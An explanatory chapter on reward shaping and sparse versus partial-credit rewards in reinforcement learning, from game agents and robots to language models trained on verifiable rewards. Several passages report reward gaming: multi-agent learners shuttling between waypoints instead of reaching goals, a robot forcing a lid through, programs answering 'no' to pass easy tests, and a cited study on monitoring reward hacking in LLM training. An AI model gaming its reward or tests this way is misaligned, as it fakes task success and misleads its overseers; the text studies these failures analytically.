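The designers subtracted 0.6 for killing an enemy because a kill also brings gold and experience, which carry large rewards of their own, and the total would otherwise get too high. A barracks is initially worth more than the win itself, which could encourage stopping halfway. But the designers multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, so after 45 minutes a barracks is worth only 6 × 0.6⁴·⁵ ≈ 0.6.

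They also subtracted the enemies' average reward from each hero's reward. Otherwise, two copies of the same agent might have done best by collecting gold without fighting. The scheme loosely follows potential-based shaping, but Berner and colleagues note that its guarantee doesn't apply. For example, an agent that gains gold keeps the reward even if it later loses the gold.

When rewarded only for winning or losing, the agent reached a TrueSkill of 155 on the scale for this version of the game, where a hand-written program scored 100. It needed far more games than the agent with intermediate rewards. It also played worse at the start of a game than near the end, where it had learned to coordinate fights. We would expect this from the credit assignment problem, since early actions are furthest from the reward.

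The two agents also differed in how far they looked ahead. For the agent with intermediate rewards, a reward 180 seconds away counted for about 37% as much as an immediate one. At that setting, a win 45 minutes away would count for less than a millionth as much, so an agent rewarded only for winning would have had almost nothing to learn from early in the game. The researchers increased the 180 seconds to an hour for that agent, which raises the weight of the same win to about 47%. Intermediate rewards therefore also let an agent learn without looking as far ahead, which usually makes learning easier.

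The agent trained with intermediate rewards later beat the world champions in April 2019 and won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Berner and colleagues left further study of training without intermediate rewards to later work, so we don't know whether an agent trained that way could have played as well.

One accidental result suggests that some of the intermediate rewards only sped up learning. Players can slow down their own creeps by standing in front of them, and OpenAI had used a special reward to teach this to the one-against-one bot. Later, a team member left a two-against-two agent training while he was on holiday, and it learned the trick without any reward for it.

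Intermediate rewards in such games can also outweigh the reward for winning. In a smaller strategy game, *Gym-μRTS* (2021) gave agents 10 for a win, 4 for each combat unit they produced and 1 for each valid attack, so producing three units was worth more than winning. The researchers acknowledged that agents could gain more reward from other activities than from winning, and they tracked wins and losses separately, as Knox recommends.

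### An equal opponent

Popov and colleagues' robot arm learned nothing when only stacked bricks earned a reward, but a reward for winning was enough in Dota 2, which takes thousands of actions, because the Dota agents trained against themselves. An agent that plays at random against its own copy wins about half its games, so the reward distinguishes good attempts from bad ones from the start. As the agent improves, so does its opponent, and it keeps winning about half the time. OpenAI calls this a "natural curriculum". To stop the agents from forgetting how to beat older strategies, OpenAI had them play a fifth of their games against past versions.

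DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, learned the board game Go in this way from a bare win or loss. After three days of training, it beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. It also had a source of guidance that the Dota agents lacked, because it knew the rules exactly and could try out continuations before each move:

1. A neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win.
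2. A search used those estimates to explore many continuations, and usually found better moves than the network's own first choices.
3. The network learned to predict both the moves that the search preferred and the eventual winner.

AlphaGo Zero received a reward only at the end of each game, with no hand-made intermediate rewards. It still got feedback on intermediate steps, because at every position the search gave the network a better move to imitate.

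### Learning from goals reached by accident

A robot practising alone with a box has no opponent at its own level, and almost all its early attempts fail in the same way. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to learn from these failures. It gives the example of a hockey player whose shot passes the net on the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player has learned something about how to hit that spot.

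Suppose an agent has five switches, all down, and the goal is to have all five up. It gets −1 for each move that leaves it short of the goal and 0 for a move that reaches it. It flips switch 2, then switch 4, and runs out of time. The method works as follows:

1. The agent receives the goal as part of its input, so that one policy can learn to reach many goals.
2. After the attempt, the program stores both moves with the original goal and their rewards of −1.
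3. It then looks at where the attempt ended, with switches 2 and 4 up, and stores a second copy of the moves with that setting as the goal.
4. It recalculates the rewards for the copy. The first move still gets −1, but the second now gets 0, because it reached the new goal.
5. The agent learns from both copies. What it learns about one goal helps with similar ones, and the goals it reaches by accident become harder as it improves.

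Relabelling goals requires a learning method that can use actions chosen for another purpose, such as Q-learning. In a test with random starting positions and targets, a standard Q-learning program with a neural network could handle at most 13 switches. With relabelled goals it handled 50, which have over a quadrillion possible settings. Andrychowicz and colleagues pointed out that a reward for closeness to the target would also have solved this toy problem, but they doubted that it would work as well on harder tasks.

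They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a point in the air, rewarding it only for success. Relabelling was crucial to learning these tasks, and it worked better with the sparse reward than with shaped ones. *ARCHER* (2018), which tested a modified version of the method, also reports that the original did poorly when the reward depended on distance from the goal.

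A likely reason is that a reward for closeness penalises unskilled attempts. Suppose a box lies 10 cm from its target and the arm loses one point at each step for every centimetre between them. An unskilled push leaves the box 8 cm away one time in four and 14 cm away otherwise, or 12.5 cm on average, so the arm loses less by never touching the box. Under the sparse reward, it loses 1 point per step in all of these cases, so a failed push adds no penalty.

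With this method, the agent learns from the outcomes of its own actions and a rule for checking which goal each outcome satisfies, so the outcomes need to vary. If the arm never touches the box, the only goal it reaches by accident is for the box to stay where it was, which it can achieve by doing nothing. In the lifting task, the researchers started half of the training attempts with the box already in the gripper because they couldn't train the arm otherwise. They later found they could drop this aid if some of the targets were on the table.

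*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), which trained a robot in simulation for use in the real world, used relabelling for a similar reason. A shaped reward might have biased the policy towards worse behaviour.

### Starting near the goal, or seeking what is new

The trick with the box already in the gripper is a simple case of a more general method, in which a designer can start the learner close to success and gradually move the starting point back. In the chain of 20 states, an agent that starts at the last state must guess one action, which takes two attempts on average. It then starts one state earlier, guesses one new action and repeats the one it knows. Learning the whole chain this way takes about 40 attempts, while an agent that always starts at the beginning and acts at random needs about a million to succeed once.

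In 2017, Carlos Florensa and colleagues automated this for simulated robots and called it a "reverse curriculum". Their program chose starting positions from which the robot succeeded sometimes but not always, and found new ones by making random movements from those. The designer has to supply one example of the finished state and a way to put the robot into the chosen positions. Positioning the robot is easy in a simulator, but with a real robot, a person or a second program has to set up the scene each time. The method also assumes that the robot can get back after random movements away from the goal, which is false if a movement breaks something it needs, such as a cup.

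A curiosity bonus rewards an agent for reaching situations unlike those it has seen. In a version that OpenAI researchers published in 2018, one neural network with fixed random settings turns each screen of a game into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The second network's predictions are good for screens like those it has seen and bad for new ones, so the agent receives the prediction error as a reward for finding new screens. The agent passed the average human score in Montezuma's Revenge, where ordinary learning programs had found almost no reward.

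Like novelty search, such a bonus drives a learner away from what it knows but not towards any particular goal. It works in Montezuma's Revenge because reaching a new room is usually progress. Andrychowicz and colleagues note that it doesn't help with their switches, which have too many settings to visit.

### A humanoid learns to run

In robotics, intermediate rewards often shape how a robot moves as well as helping it succeed. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues compared two ways of adding them. They trained a simulated MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot, to run and turn at commanded speeds. The basic reward function rewarded both aims and penalised falls, jerky movement and strained joints. They then added rewards for staying upright, keeping the body 0.6 metres above the ground and holding the legs symmetrically.

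They tested the basic reward alone, with the additions as plain bonuses, and with the same additions as potentials, running each version ten times. They judged all three by the basic reward.

Training with potentials, plain bonuses or the basic reward alone reached a similar score within 1,000 rounds, which took about half an hour. Potentials gave a slightly higher score slightly sooner. Their results also varied much less between runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for plain bonuses and 2.03 for the basic reward alone.

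The robots trained on the basic reward alone tended to run with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. Both kinds of added reward corrected this. The robots trained with potentials also scored slightly higher on the basic reward than those trained without additions, so the basic reward didn't favour the inward gait. The robots trained on the basic reward alone had probably settled on that gait early because it kept them from falling sideways, and then never found the better one.

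But plain bonuses also changed the robots' objective. Robots with the height bonus ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target the designers had picked by hand. Robots given the same preference as a potential ran at 0.639 metres, above the target by nearly 5% of the robot's height.

The difference was clearest when the researchers varied each weight from a tenth to ten times its normal value. Results with potentials changed little over most of this range. When plain bonuses were large, the robots collected them at the expense of running well. The bonus for staying upright did the most harm, because a running body has to lean and sway.

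### Why robotics still uses plain bonuses

Jeon and colleagues observe that most successful robots trained by reinforcement learning have used plain bonuses. Their own study points to several reasons.

Designers usually write rewards as a function of the robot's current state, such as its height or its distance from a reference movement. They can convert any such reward into a potential, but they see little reason to do so if the robot learns about as fast without the conversion. Often they also want the bonus to change the final behaviour. Some designers, for example, reward a four-legged robot for matching recordings of real dogs. If the basic reward only measures speed, a potential would leave the robot free to use any fast gait, however ugly, while a plain bonus favours the natural one. The bonus is then part of the goal, and the designer wants a change in behaviour that the theorem says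 a potential cannot produce.

The formula also causes trouble when a robot acts many times a second. Suppose a robot that makes 100 decisions a second improves its posture, and its potential rises from 0.900 to 0.905 in one step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the extra reward is

0.99 × 0.905 − 0.900 ≈ −0.004.

The robot loses reward for improving, because the discount, γ, takes away more than the improvement adds. This cancels out over a whole run, but it can mislead a program that is still learning. Jeon and colleagues found that the discount made training unstable, as Grześ and Kudenko had in 2009, so they left γ out of the potential-based rewards. Training became faster and more stable, but they gave up the guarantee that the added rewards don't change which policy is best.

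A short calculation shows how much they gave up. If the extra reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s) and the learner still discounts by γ, the total over an endless path is

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …].

The learner in effect receives a plain bonus, but with γ at 0.99 it is only a hundredth of the usual size, which probably helps explain why large weights did so little harm. Jeon and colleagues recommend the potential form wherever possible, mainly because it is easier to tune, but they tested only one simulated robot on one task.

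### Rewards written by language models

Designers mostly write rewards by trial and error, so a program can do much of the work. Eureka, a system presented in 2023 by researchers from Nvidia and several universities, gave a language model the code of a simulated task and a description of the goal. The model wrote several reward functions, and Eureka trained a robot with each one. Eureka then reported to the model how often each robot had succeeded and how each part of the reward had changed during training, and the model wrote improved versions. On 83% of 29 tasks, the robots did better than robots trained with rewards written by human experts.

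Eureka still needed people to define success, because it chose between rewards using a separate measure of success. In effect, it searched for solutions to the optimal reward problem of Singh, Lewis and Barto, with a language model proposing rewards and a fast simulator testing them. Like Booth and colleagues' participants, it could therefore overfit a reward to the learning program it used for testing. In 2024, DrEureka extended the method to robots that learn in simulation and then act in the real world.

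Real robots seldom have the exact object positions that a simulator provides, so a reward written as code may lack the inputs it needs. Later systems often score camera images instead. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) trains a small network on top of existing vision and language models to predict a dense reward from the features those models extract. Other systems prompt a large model to estimate the robot's progress directly.

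### Progress scores from images

*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents VLAC, a model that takes two camera images and an instruction and estimates how much progress the robot made between the images and whether the task is complete. Its training data include many examples of robots getting stuck or undoing their own work. On four tasks with real robots, the success rate rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. These figures compare the robots before and after training, so the gain could come from practice in general rather than from dense rewards.

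*RoboReward* (2026) compares intermediate rewards with plain success more directly. A real robot arm practised two tasks under three kinds of reward. In one condition, a person gave it 1 for success and 0 otherwise. In the other two, the RoboReward model and Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 respectively scored its progress from 1 to 5. The arm improved most with the human's reward. RoboReward's scores worked substantially better than Gemini's and closed much of the gap with the human's reward.

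An accurate reward for success alone beat a less accurate score with more levels. But the scores arrived only at the end of each attempt, so the experiment tests partial credit for whole attempts, not for single steps. The researchers measured success over 20 trials, so the margin of error is about 20 percentage points when the true rate is near a half. The human reward also requires a person to watch every attempt, so a slightly worse automatic score may still be more practical.

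Scoring every step is harder for the model. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) warns that general vision-language models don't produce scores that change smoothly from one moment to the next, and that small inconsistencies can misdirect exploration. Models trained on robot recordings are more accurate, but they may misjudge scenes that differ only in appearance from their training data. The paper's system learns a smoother score from a few demonstrations and uses it for potential-based shaping.

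In the potential-based form, a model scores single images and the reward is the difference between successive scores, so the model's errors cancel out over a round trip. They may not cancel if the model judges pairs of images, as VLAC does. If such a model scored a movement at +0.10 and the reverse movement at −0.08, a robot could earn 0.02 for every round trip, much like Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle. Training on examples of lost progress should make such errors rarer, but it can't rule them out.

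*Large Reward Models* (2026) also uses vision-language models to produce rewards while a robot practises. It shows runs on real robots in which this practice corrected several kinds of failure.

### Penalties for needing help

A person who supervises a robot can supply intermediate rewards just by taking over when something goes wrong. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea. The robot first learns a policy that imitates 20 human demonstrations. This policy then stays fixed while a second policy learns corrections to add to its actions. When the robot seems about to fail, the operator takes control, brings it back to a safe position and returns control to it.

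The robot earns 10 for success and loses 2 for failure. It also loses reward for the three actions just before the operator takes over:

| Action before the takeover | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Last | 0.05 |
| Second to last | 0.03 |
| Third to last | 0.018 |

The penalties are smaller for earlier actions because those are less likely to have caused the problem. The robot takes seven actions a second, so the penalties cover less than half a second. They apply only to the first two takeovers in an attempt, so a robot can lose at most about 0.2 this way, or 2% of the reward for success.

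Even so, these small penalties made a large difference. On an easy version of putting a peg into a hole, the full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalties, the robot was at 92% after 30 minutes, hadn't finished learning and still needed regular help. Training the corrections to imitate the operator's actions directly mattered more. Without this, success fell to 20%.

They tested this only on the easy peg task, so the penalties may have a larger or smaller effect on their harder tasks, such as routing a cable. A robot might also learn to avoid takeovers instead of doing the task, for example by moving so cautiously that nobody steps in. Keeping the penalties small and penalizing failure separately both reduce this risk.

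The study also reports a failure of a competing method, HIL-SERL, which learns the whole policy with human help. Its robot had to fit a lid into an opening one edge first. In 16% of the final tests, it pushed the lid straight through the opening, which could damage the parts. If the test had checked only whether the lid had gone in, the robot would have received a perfect score. So sparse rewards can have loopholes too, if their test for success is too simple.

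### Several agents at once

Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, tried to learn a dense reward automatically for several agents that train together. Each agent moves around a grid with obstacles towards its own goal and receives a new goal when it arrives. The original reward was 0.01 for each waypoint on the way. The researchers made it sparse by giving agents the accumulated total only every 20 steps.

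ARMS alternates between training the agents with the current learned reward, while storing pieces of their paths, and updating that reward. To update it, the program compares pairs of pieces and adjusts the learned reward so that the piece with more original reward also gets a higher total under the learned reward. Abboud and Gal prove that the Nash equilibria stay the same if both rewards rank all possible paths identically and actions have predictable results, but a reward that a network learns from samples will match the ranking only approximately.

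They compared ARMS with no shaping and with a potential based on distance from the goal, using ten runs of each. With 16 agents and one of the two learning algorithms they tested, the original reward collected by the end of training was as follows:

| Steps between payments | No shaping | Distance potential | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,619 | 1,601 | 2,249 |
| 20 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 30 | 763 | 905 | 1,800 |

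ARMS's advantage grew as rewards became rarer. It had no advantage when the agents received the original reward at every step, which fits the idea that intermediate rewards help mainly by shortening the delay between actions and rewards.

However, the agents that earned these high totals almost never reached their goals. A group of 16 agents reached about one goal in every two 256-step tests. They had learned to move back and forth, collecting the reward for a waypoint on about half their steps. The original reward already allowed this, and ARMS reproduced the flaw because it learned to rank paths by that reward. The learned reward then worsened the problem, because it was trained mostly on the repetitive paths it had encouraged. Bahrpeyma lists the stability of learners whose rewards change during learning as an unresolved problem in the field.

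The problem lessened when the agents were made to explore much more. A group of 16 then reached about eight goals per test, although the number varied widely, and a group of 32 reached about 30. On 50 unfamiliar maps, 16 agents trained with ARMS collided about a third less often than those trained with the other rewards. But Abboud and Gal report the number of goals reached only for ARMS, so their results don't establish that agents trained with it reach more goals than the others.

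## Can partial credit teach a language model something it never does?

A robot arm making random movements almost never stacks two bricks, but a language model may already solve a hard problem once in every few attempts, because it has trained on huge amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins. A reward for correct answers alone can then be enough to improve it. That reward works poorly on problems the model never, or almost never, solves. A model's coverage is the probability that it produces the target behaviour before reinforcement learning starts.

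In mathematics and programming, the usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, and a program scores each one by comparing its final answer with the known answer or by running its code on tests. Training then makes the attempts that scored above average more likely and those that scored below average less likely.

### Eight attempts at one problem

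An attempt's advantage measures how far its reward is above or below average. As Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, older methods trained a second network to estimate the average. The popular algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimization) saves memory by using the average of the group instead:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

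Suppose the model makes eight attempts, earning 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one attempt succeeds, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The successful attempt has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4, so training pushes the model strongly towards the successful attempt.

If all eight attempts fail, the average is 0 and every advantage is 0 (a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that such a problem contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update, even though the model has the most to learn from problems of this kind. Every advantage is also 0 when all eight attempts succeed, but then the model has little left to learn.

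A graded mark can separate the failures. Suppose the task is to write a program, and the reward is the fraction of ten tests that it passes. None of these eight attempts passes them all:

| Tests passed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage, all-or-nothing mark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage, graded mark | −1.4 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.1 |

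Training with the graded mark makes programs like the last one more common. This helps only if a program that passes five tests is a better starting point for a correct program than one that passes two.

With the all-or-nothing mark, the chance that a group contains a success is 1 − (1 − p)⁸, where p is the model's coverage. At a coverage of 3.5%, about a quarter of groups contain one. At 0.5%, one in 25 does, and at one in a million, one in 125,000 does.

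### Does training add abilities or strengthen old ones?

If training can only reinforce attempts the model already makes, it may never add an ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

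The measure can fall while ordinary accuracy rises. Suppose a model solves each of two problems on 10% of its attempts. After training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. Its average accuracy has risen from 10% to 45%, but with 256 attempts at each problem it now solves only one, whereas before it would almost certainly have solved both.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models they were trained from overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. When the researchers trained a model themselves, its single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but its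 pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

A base model could get some answers right by luck, so researchers read its reasoning on 25 of the hardest questions it had solved in a set of school mathematics problems. For 24 of them, at least one attempt contained a correct derivation. Models trained with reinforcement learning could solve almost no problems that their base models couldn't. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions, did widen the range of problems a model could solve.

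Other studies found less uniform results. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model overtook its trained version, but a 32-billion-parameter base model never did. It also warns that pass@k is sensitive to sampling settings.

Others object that a model can gain an ability by combining old ones. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora trained a model on puzzles that involve combining given numbers to reach a target. This helped it with larger puzzles and with expressions whose structure it had not seen in training. However, *OMEGA* (2025) found that models which had learned two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement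 learning extended a model's ability from two-part chains of calculations to chains of three to five parts, but only if earlier fine-tuning had included two-part examples. Without them, it brought no improvement, even though the model had each separate skill.

Researchers have also studied the models' internal representations. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes 13 internal features that had no detectable link with reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, and interprets them as evidence of new reasoning behaviour. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which outputs a model produces without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. Both findings can be true, since they concern different parts of what a model represents.

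*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), a preprint by an individual researcher, is the broadest check of released models. Yang compared 20 models trained on final answers with the models they had started from, giving each eight attempts at problems in physics and mathematics. The trained models improved partly by finishing more answers within the length limit, and partly by more often solving problems that the starting model sometimes solved. Problems that the starting model had answered wrongly all eight times accounted for at most 2.1 percentage points of the improvement. Yang then examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of these apparent gains held up after further attempts or a reading of the solutions.

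So the usual way of training on final answers adds few abilities, as the group of eight failures would lead us to expect. This leaves open whether a different reward or different training data could add more.

Cai and colleagues changed the training data, picking 20 problems near the edge of a model's ability from those it solved only after many attempts or not at all in 256. The model learned to imitate a stronger model's solutions, then went through ordinary reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points above the base models', while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Some of this gain may be distillation, because the new ideas came from the stronger model. Outside help doesn't always carry over, though. Yang tried five ways of giving a model the physical set-up of problems it almost never solved. None detectably improved its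 results on new problems compared with plain reinforcement learning, but the experiment was small.

### One line from a film

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, changed the reward instead. They also manipulated coverage directly, using a task simple enough that they could measure it. The model had to produce a line from a film, "life is like a box of chocolates you never know what youre gonna get". The all-or-nothing reward was 0 if the model didn't produce the line and 1 if it did, minus up to 0.5 for any extra text.

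The table below gives the results for the four unmodified models on 10,000 samples, before training and after training with the all-or-nothing reward. The last column gives the results with a graded reward.

| Model | Before training | After all-or-nothing reward | After graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
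| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

With the all-or-nothing reward, Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 training steps and then learned the line almost perfectly. Qwen3-1.7B began at about 0.5% and reached 10%, still far from learning the line reliably. Clay and colleagues write that it "failed entirely", but the 10% in their own table is an improvement.

These models differ in more than coverage, so Clay and colleagues also made variants of each. They fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B on a mixture in which one text in five was the target line, which raised its coverage from 0.31% to about 8%. With the same all-or-nothing reward, this variant reached 92.5%, while the unmodified model stayed below 1%. They also trained a variant of each model to avoid the line. Coverage in these variants fell to zero and stayed there, whichever reward they used. This is good evidence that coverage largely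 determined the outcome, although fine-tuning may have changed the models in other ways.

The graded reward used edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. If D is the distance between the model's text and the target, and n is the length of the longer of the two, then

reward = max(0, 1 − D/n)

The target is 68 characters long. A model that writes "you're" with an apostrophe but is otherwise correct has D = 1 and n = 69, so it scores about 0.986, while the all-or-nothing reward gives it 0. Credit for near misses raised Qwen3-1.7B from 0.48% to 48.8%.

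The high reward for near misses may also explain why the model stopped there, since a model that reliably earns 0.986 can gain only 0.014 more by producing the exact line. Clay and colleagues suggest that edit distance gives too little incentive to prefer the exact text to a close approximation. They found that a model that had already seen the line in fine-tuning produced fewer exact matches under the graded reward than under the all-or-nothing one.

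### Five steps of one competition problem

Clay and colleagues then tried a problem from the 2025 AIME, which asks for the number of pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy

12x² − xy − 6y² = 0.

The left side factorises into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y), so a pair is a solution if either bracket is zero. The first bracket gives 51 pairs and the second 67, which makes 118. Both counts include the pair (0, 0), so the answer is 117.

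A larger language model read each finished attempt and checked it for five partial results:

| Partial result | Credit |
|---|---|
| Starting on a correct algebraic route, such as factorising | 0.05 |
| Finding how x and y are related in each case | 0.05 |
| Applying the limits of −100 and 100 correctly | 0.10 |
| Counting the solutions correctly for at least one case | 0.15 |
| Subtracting the pair that both cases share | 0.25 |

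The right answer earned 1 whatever the steps, and the near miss of 118 earned 0.6. Clay and colleagues gave later steps more credit because they worried that, with equal credit, a model might complete three steps and stop, like the robot arm that held on to its brick. They also deducted 0.3 from attempts that looped without reaching the answer, since models trained on graded rewards often repeat early steps that earn credit. Attempts that didn't present a final answer in the required form lost 0.5.

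The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved the problem in 3.9% of 128 attempts before training. Its success rate rose to 10.2% after training with a reward for the right answer alone, and to 92.2% after training with partial credit. A variant that had already practised the correct solution reached about 86% with either reward. Clay and colleagues report that the model without this practice combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the practised one.

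Coverage alone doesn't determine how well a model learns from the all-or-nothing reward. One model with 3.5% coverage of the film line learned it almost perfectly, but 3.9% coverage on the equation led only to 10.2%. The tasks and models differ, so there is no general threshold above which partial credit becomes unnecessary.

Clay and colleagues also trained a variant to avoid the correct answer. It never gave the correct answer after training with either reward, but its average partial credit rose to about 0.6. They take this to mean that it relearned the intermediate steps. But an answer of 118 also earns 0.6, so the variant may have just learned to give that near miss.

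### How far do these results generalise?

Both rewards depended on knowing the solution in advance. Edit distance compares every attempt with the complete target, which is much like rewarding each correct switch on the lock. A designer with that much information could teach the model the line by fine-tuning, as Clay and colleagues did to make their high-coverage variants. The five partial results came from people who had already solved the equation. The model was tested only on the problem it had practised, so its score of 92.2% doesn't show that it became better at any other equation.

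Clay and colleagues present their set-up as idealised, but it is still evidence of what is possible. When they changed only the reward and kept the same model and problem, success rose from 10.2% to 92.2%. The failure with the all-or-nothing reward was therefore not a fixed limit of reinforcement learning.

They also say that their finding contradicts the view of Yue and colleagues that training stays within the base model's abilities. The numbers don't quite support this. A model that produces the line 0.48% of the time has about a 71% chance of producing it at least once in 256 attempts, and a model that succeeds on the equation 3.9% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once. By the pass@256 measure, both models could already do what they later learned to do reliably. Where none of 10,000 samples succeeded, partial credit based on edit distance didn't help either.

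### Credit per test, then credit for success only

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried a harder case in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted Manufactoria, a computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model had to write the factory as a program in a language the researchers had invented, so it couldn't have seen any solutions before. In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

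The model, with 4 billion parameters, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. At every training step it wrote 16 programs for each of 48 puzzles, 768 in all. Sun and colleagues compared three rewards:

- With a reward only for passing every test, training made no progress.
- With a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed, the score rose at first but levelled off after about 100 steps. Fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test.
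- When they used the fraction for the first 100 steps or so and then paid only for a full pass, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps. Then it rose abruptly, and the model ended up solving nearly all of 100 puzzles that it hadn't trained on.

The researchers call the abrupt rise "grokking", a term for sudden improvement after a long period of apparently useless training. If one program in 10,000 succeeds and each step samples 768 programs, only about one step in 13 contains a success, so the full-pass reward provides very little training signal at the start. But each success makes similar programs more likely, so the next one comes sooner, much as a rare variant spreads through a population slowly and then quickly.

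In this experiment, partial credit raised coverage from nothing measurable to a level the full-pass reward could build on, but it didn't teach the target behaviour. The researchers then withdrew the partial credit, just as Skinner withdrew food for early approximations. By contrast, the EQU experiment kept rewarding the simpler functions throughout.

This result answers Yue and colleagues better than the film line or the equation does, because the model had failed all 128 attempts and was later tested on new puzzles. A model that fails 128 times on one puzzle could still have a success rate of up to about 2%, but the same failure across a family of puzzles means the average rate is far lower. Each training step only strengthens programs the model already writes, but over hundreds of steps its programs can change so much that it starts writing some it practically never wrote before.

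The method didn't work on PREPEND, a harder family of puzzles. The fraction of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and no program ever passed all the tests.

Easier puzzles could replace partial credit on HAS, but only if they were of the right kind. After some basic puzzles, a model that practised on a family that also involved recognising colour patterns came close to mastering HAS. When it practised instead on an equally difficult family that treated the colours as binary numbers, its performance on HAS levelled off at a low level. To choose the right family, a designer would have needed to know which skill HAS required. Credit per test doesn't require this choice, which is its main advantage over a sequence of tasks.

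Sun and colleagues also saved successful programs and showed them to the model again when the same puzzle came up. This made the abrupt rise come earlier, but the model then took longer to reach its final level. Telling the model which tests it had failed also brought the rise forward, but made training less stable.

A model may still learn only narrow skills this way. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the model to write programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside moving shapes. It could already solve some of the easiest versions, so they rewarded only full passes. After training, it solved 60–70% of problems that combined two kinds of motion it had practised separately, up from almost none. It still solved almost no problems that required a new idea, such as working out when the bouncing would repeat exactly.

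### Should a program earn credit for each test it passes?

Programming suits partial credit unusually well because the tests already exist, running them takes little compute, and no person or trained model has to judge which steps of the reasoning were good. Sun and colleagues found that credit per test also helps when a model already succeeds occasionally. On a family of puzzles the model occasionally solved, 100 steps of training with credit per test made later training with full-pass rewards faster and steadier than using full-pass rewards from the start.

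The main objection is that a model can get credit from the easy tests alone. Suppose a program has to report whether a number is prime, and eight of its ten tests use numbers that aren't. A program that always answers "no" scores 0.8 without doing any arithmetic, while a real attempt that makes mistakes with large numbers might pass only five tests and score 0.5. Training then makes the program that always answers "no" more common. Once all eight attempts in a group are that program, they all score 0.8, so every advantage is zero and the rewards no longer change the model. The full-pass reward gives both programs zero, so it favours neither.

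DeepCoder, an open programming model with 14 billion parameters released in 2025, was rewarded only for programs that passed every test run on them. Its developers were concerned that rewarding the fraction of tests passed would teach the model to print the answers to known tests or to settle for simple cases. The strict rule was workable because the starting model had already learned to reason by imitating a much stronger one, so full passes were common enough to learn from. A small model working in an unfamiliar language lacks that preparation.

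There is little evidence on how often this objection matters in practice. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared a reward for each test passed with a reward only for passing every test, and found no statistically significant difference in reward hacking.

Sun and colleagues gave partial credit first and then rewarded only full passes, which removes part of the danger. After the switch, the program that always answers "no" gets no reward. But if the model has by then stopped writing anything else, no attempt will succeed, and the all-or-nothing reward will again give no signal. A designer can check for this by counting full passes, as well as tracking the average score, before withdrawing the partial credit.

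## Does grading each reasoning step beat grading the answer?

A programmer can run an unfinished program against tests, but there is no such test for the third line of an algebra solution, so a person or another model has to judge whether it deserves credit. A process reward model is a language model trained to read a problem and the solution so far and score the latest step. An outcome reward model also scores solutions, but it learns only from whether their final answers were right.

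Either kind of grader can pick the best of several finished solutions or supply the reward for training another model. A grader that picks well may still fail in training, because the model being trained changes its solutions to suit the grader.

### How to build a step grader

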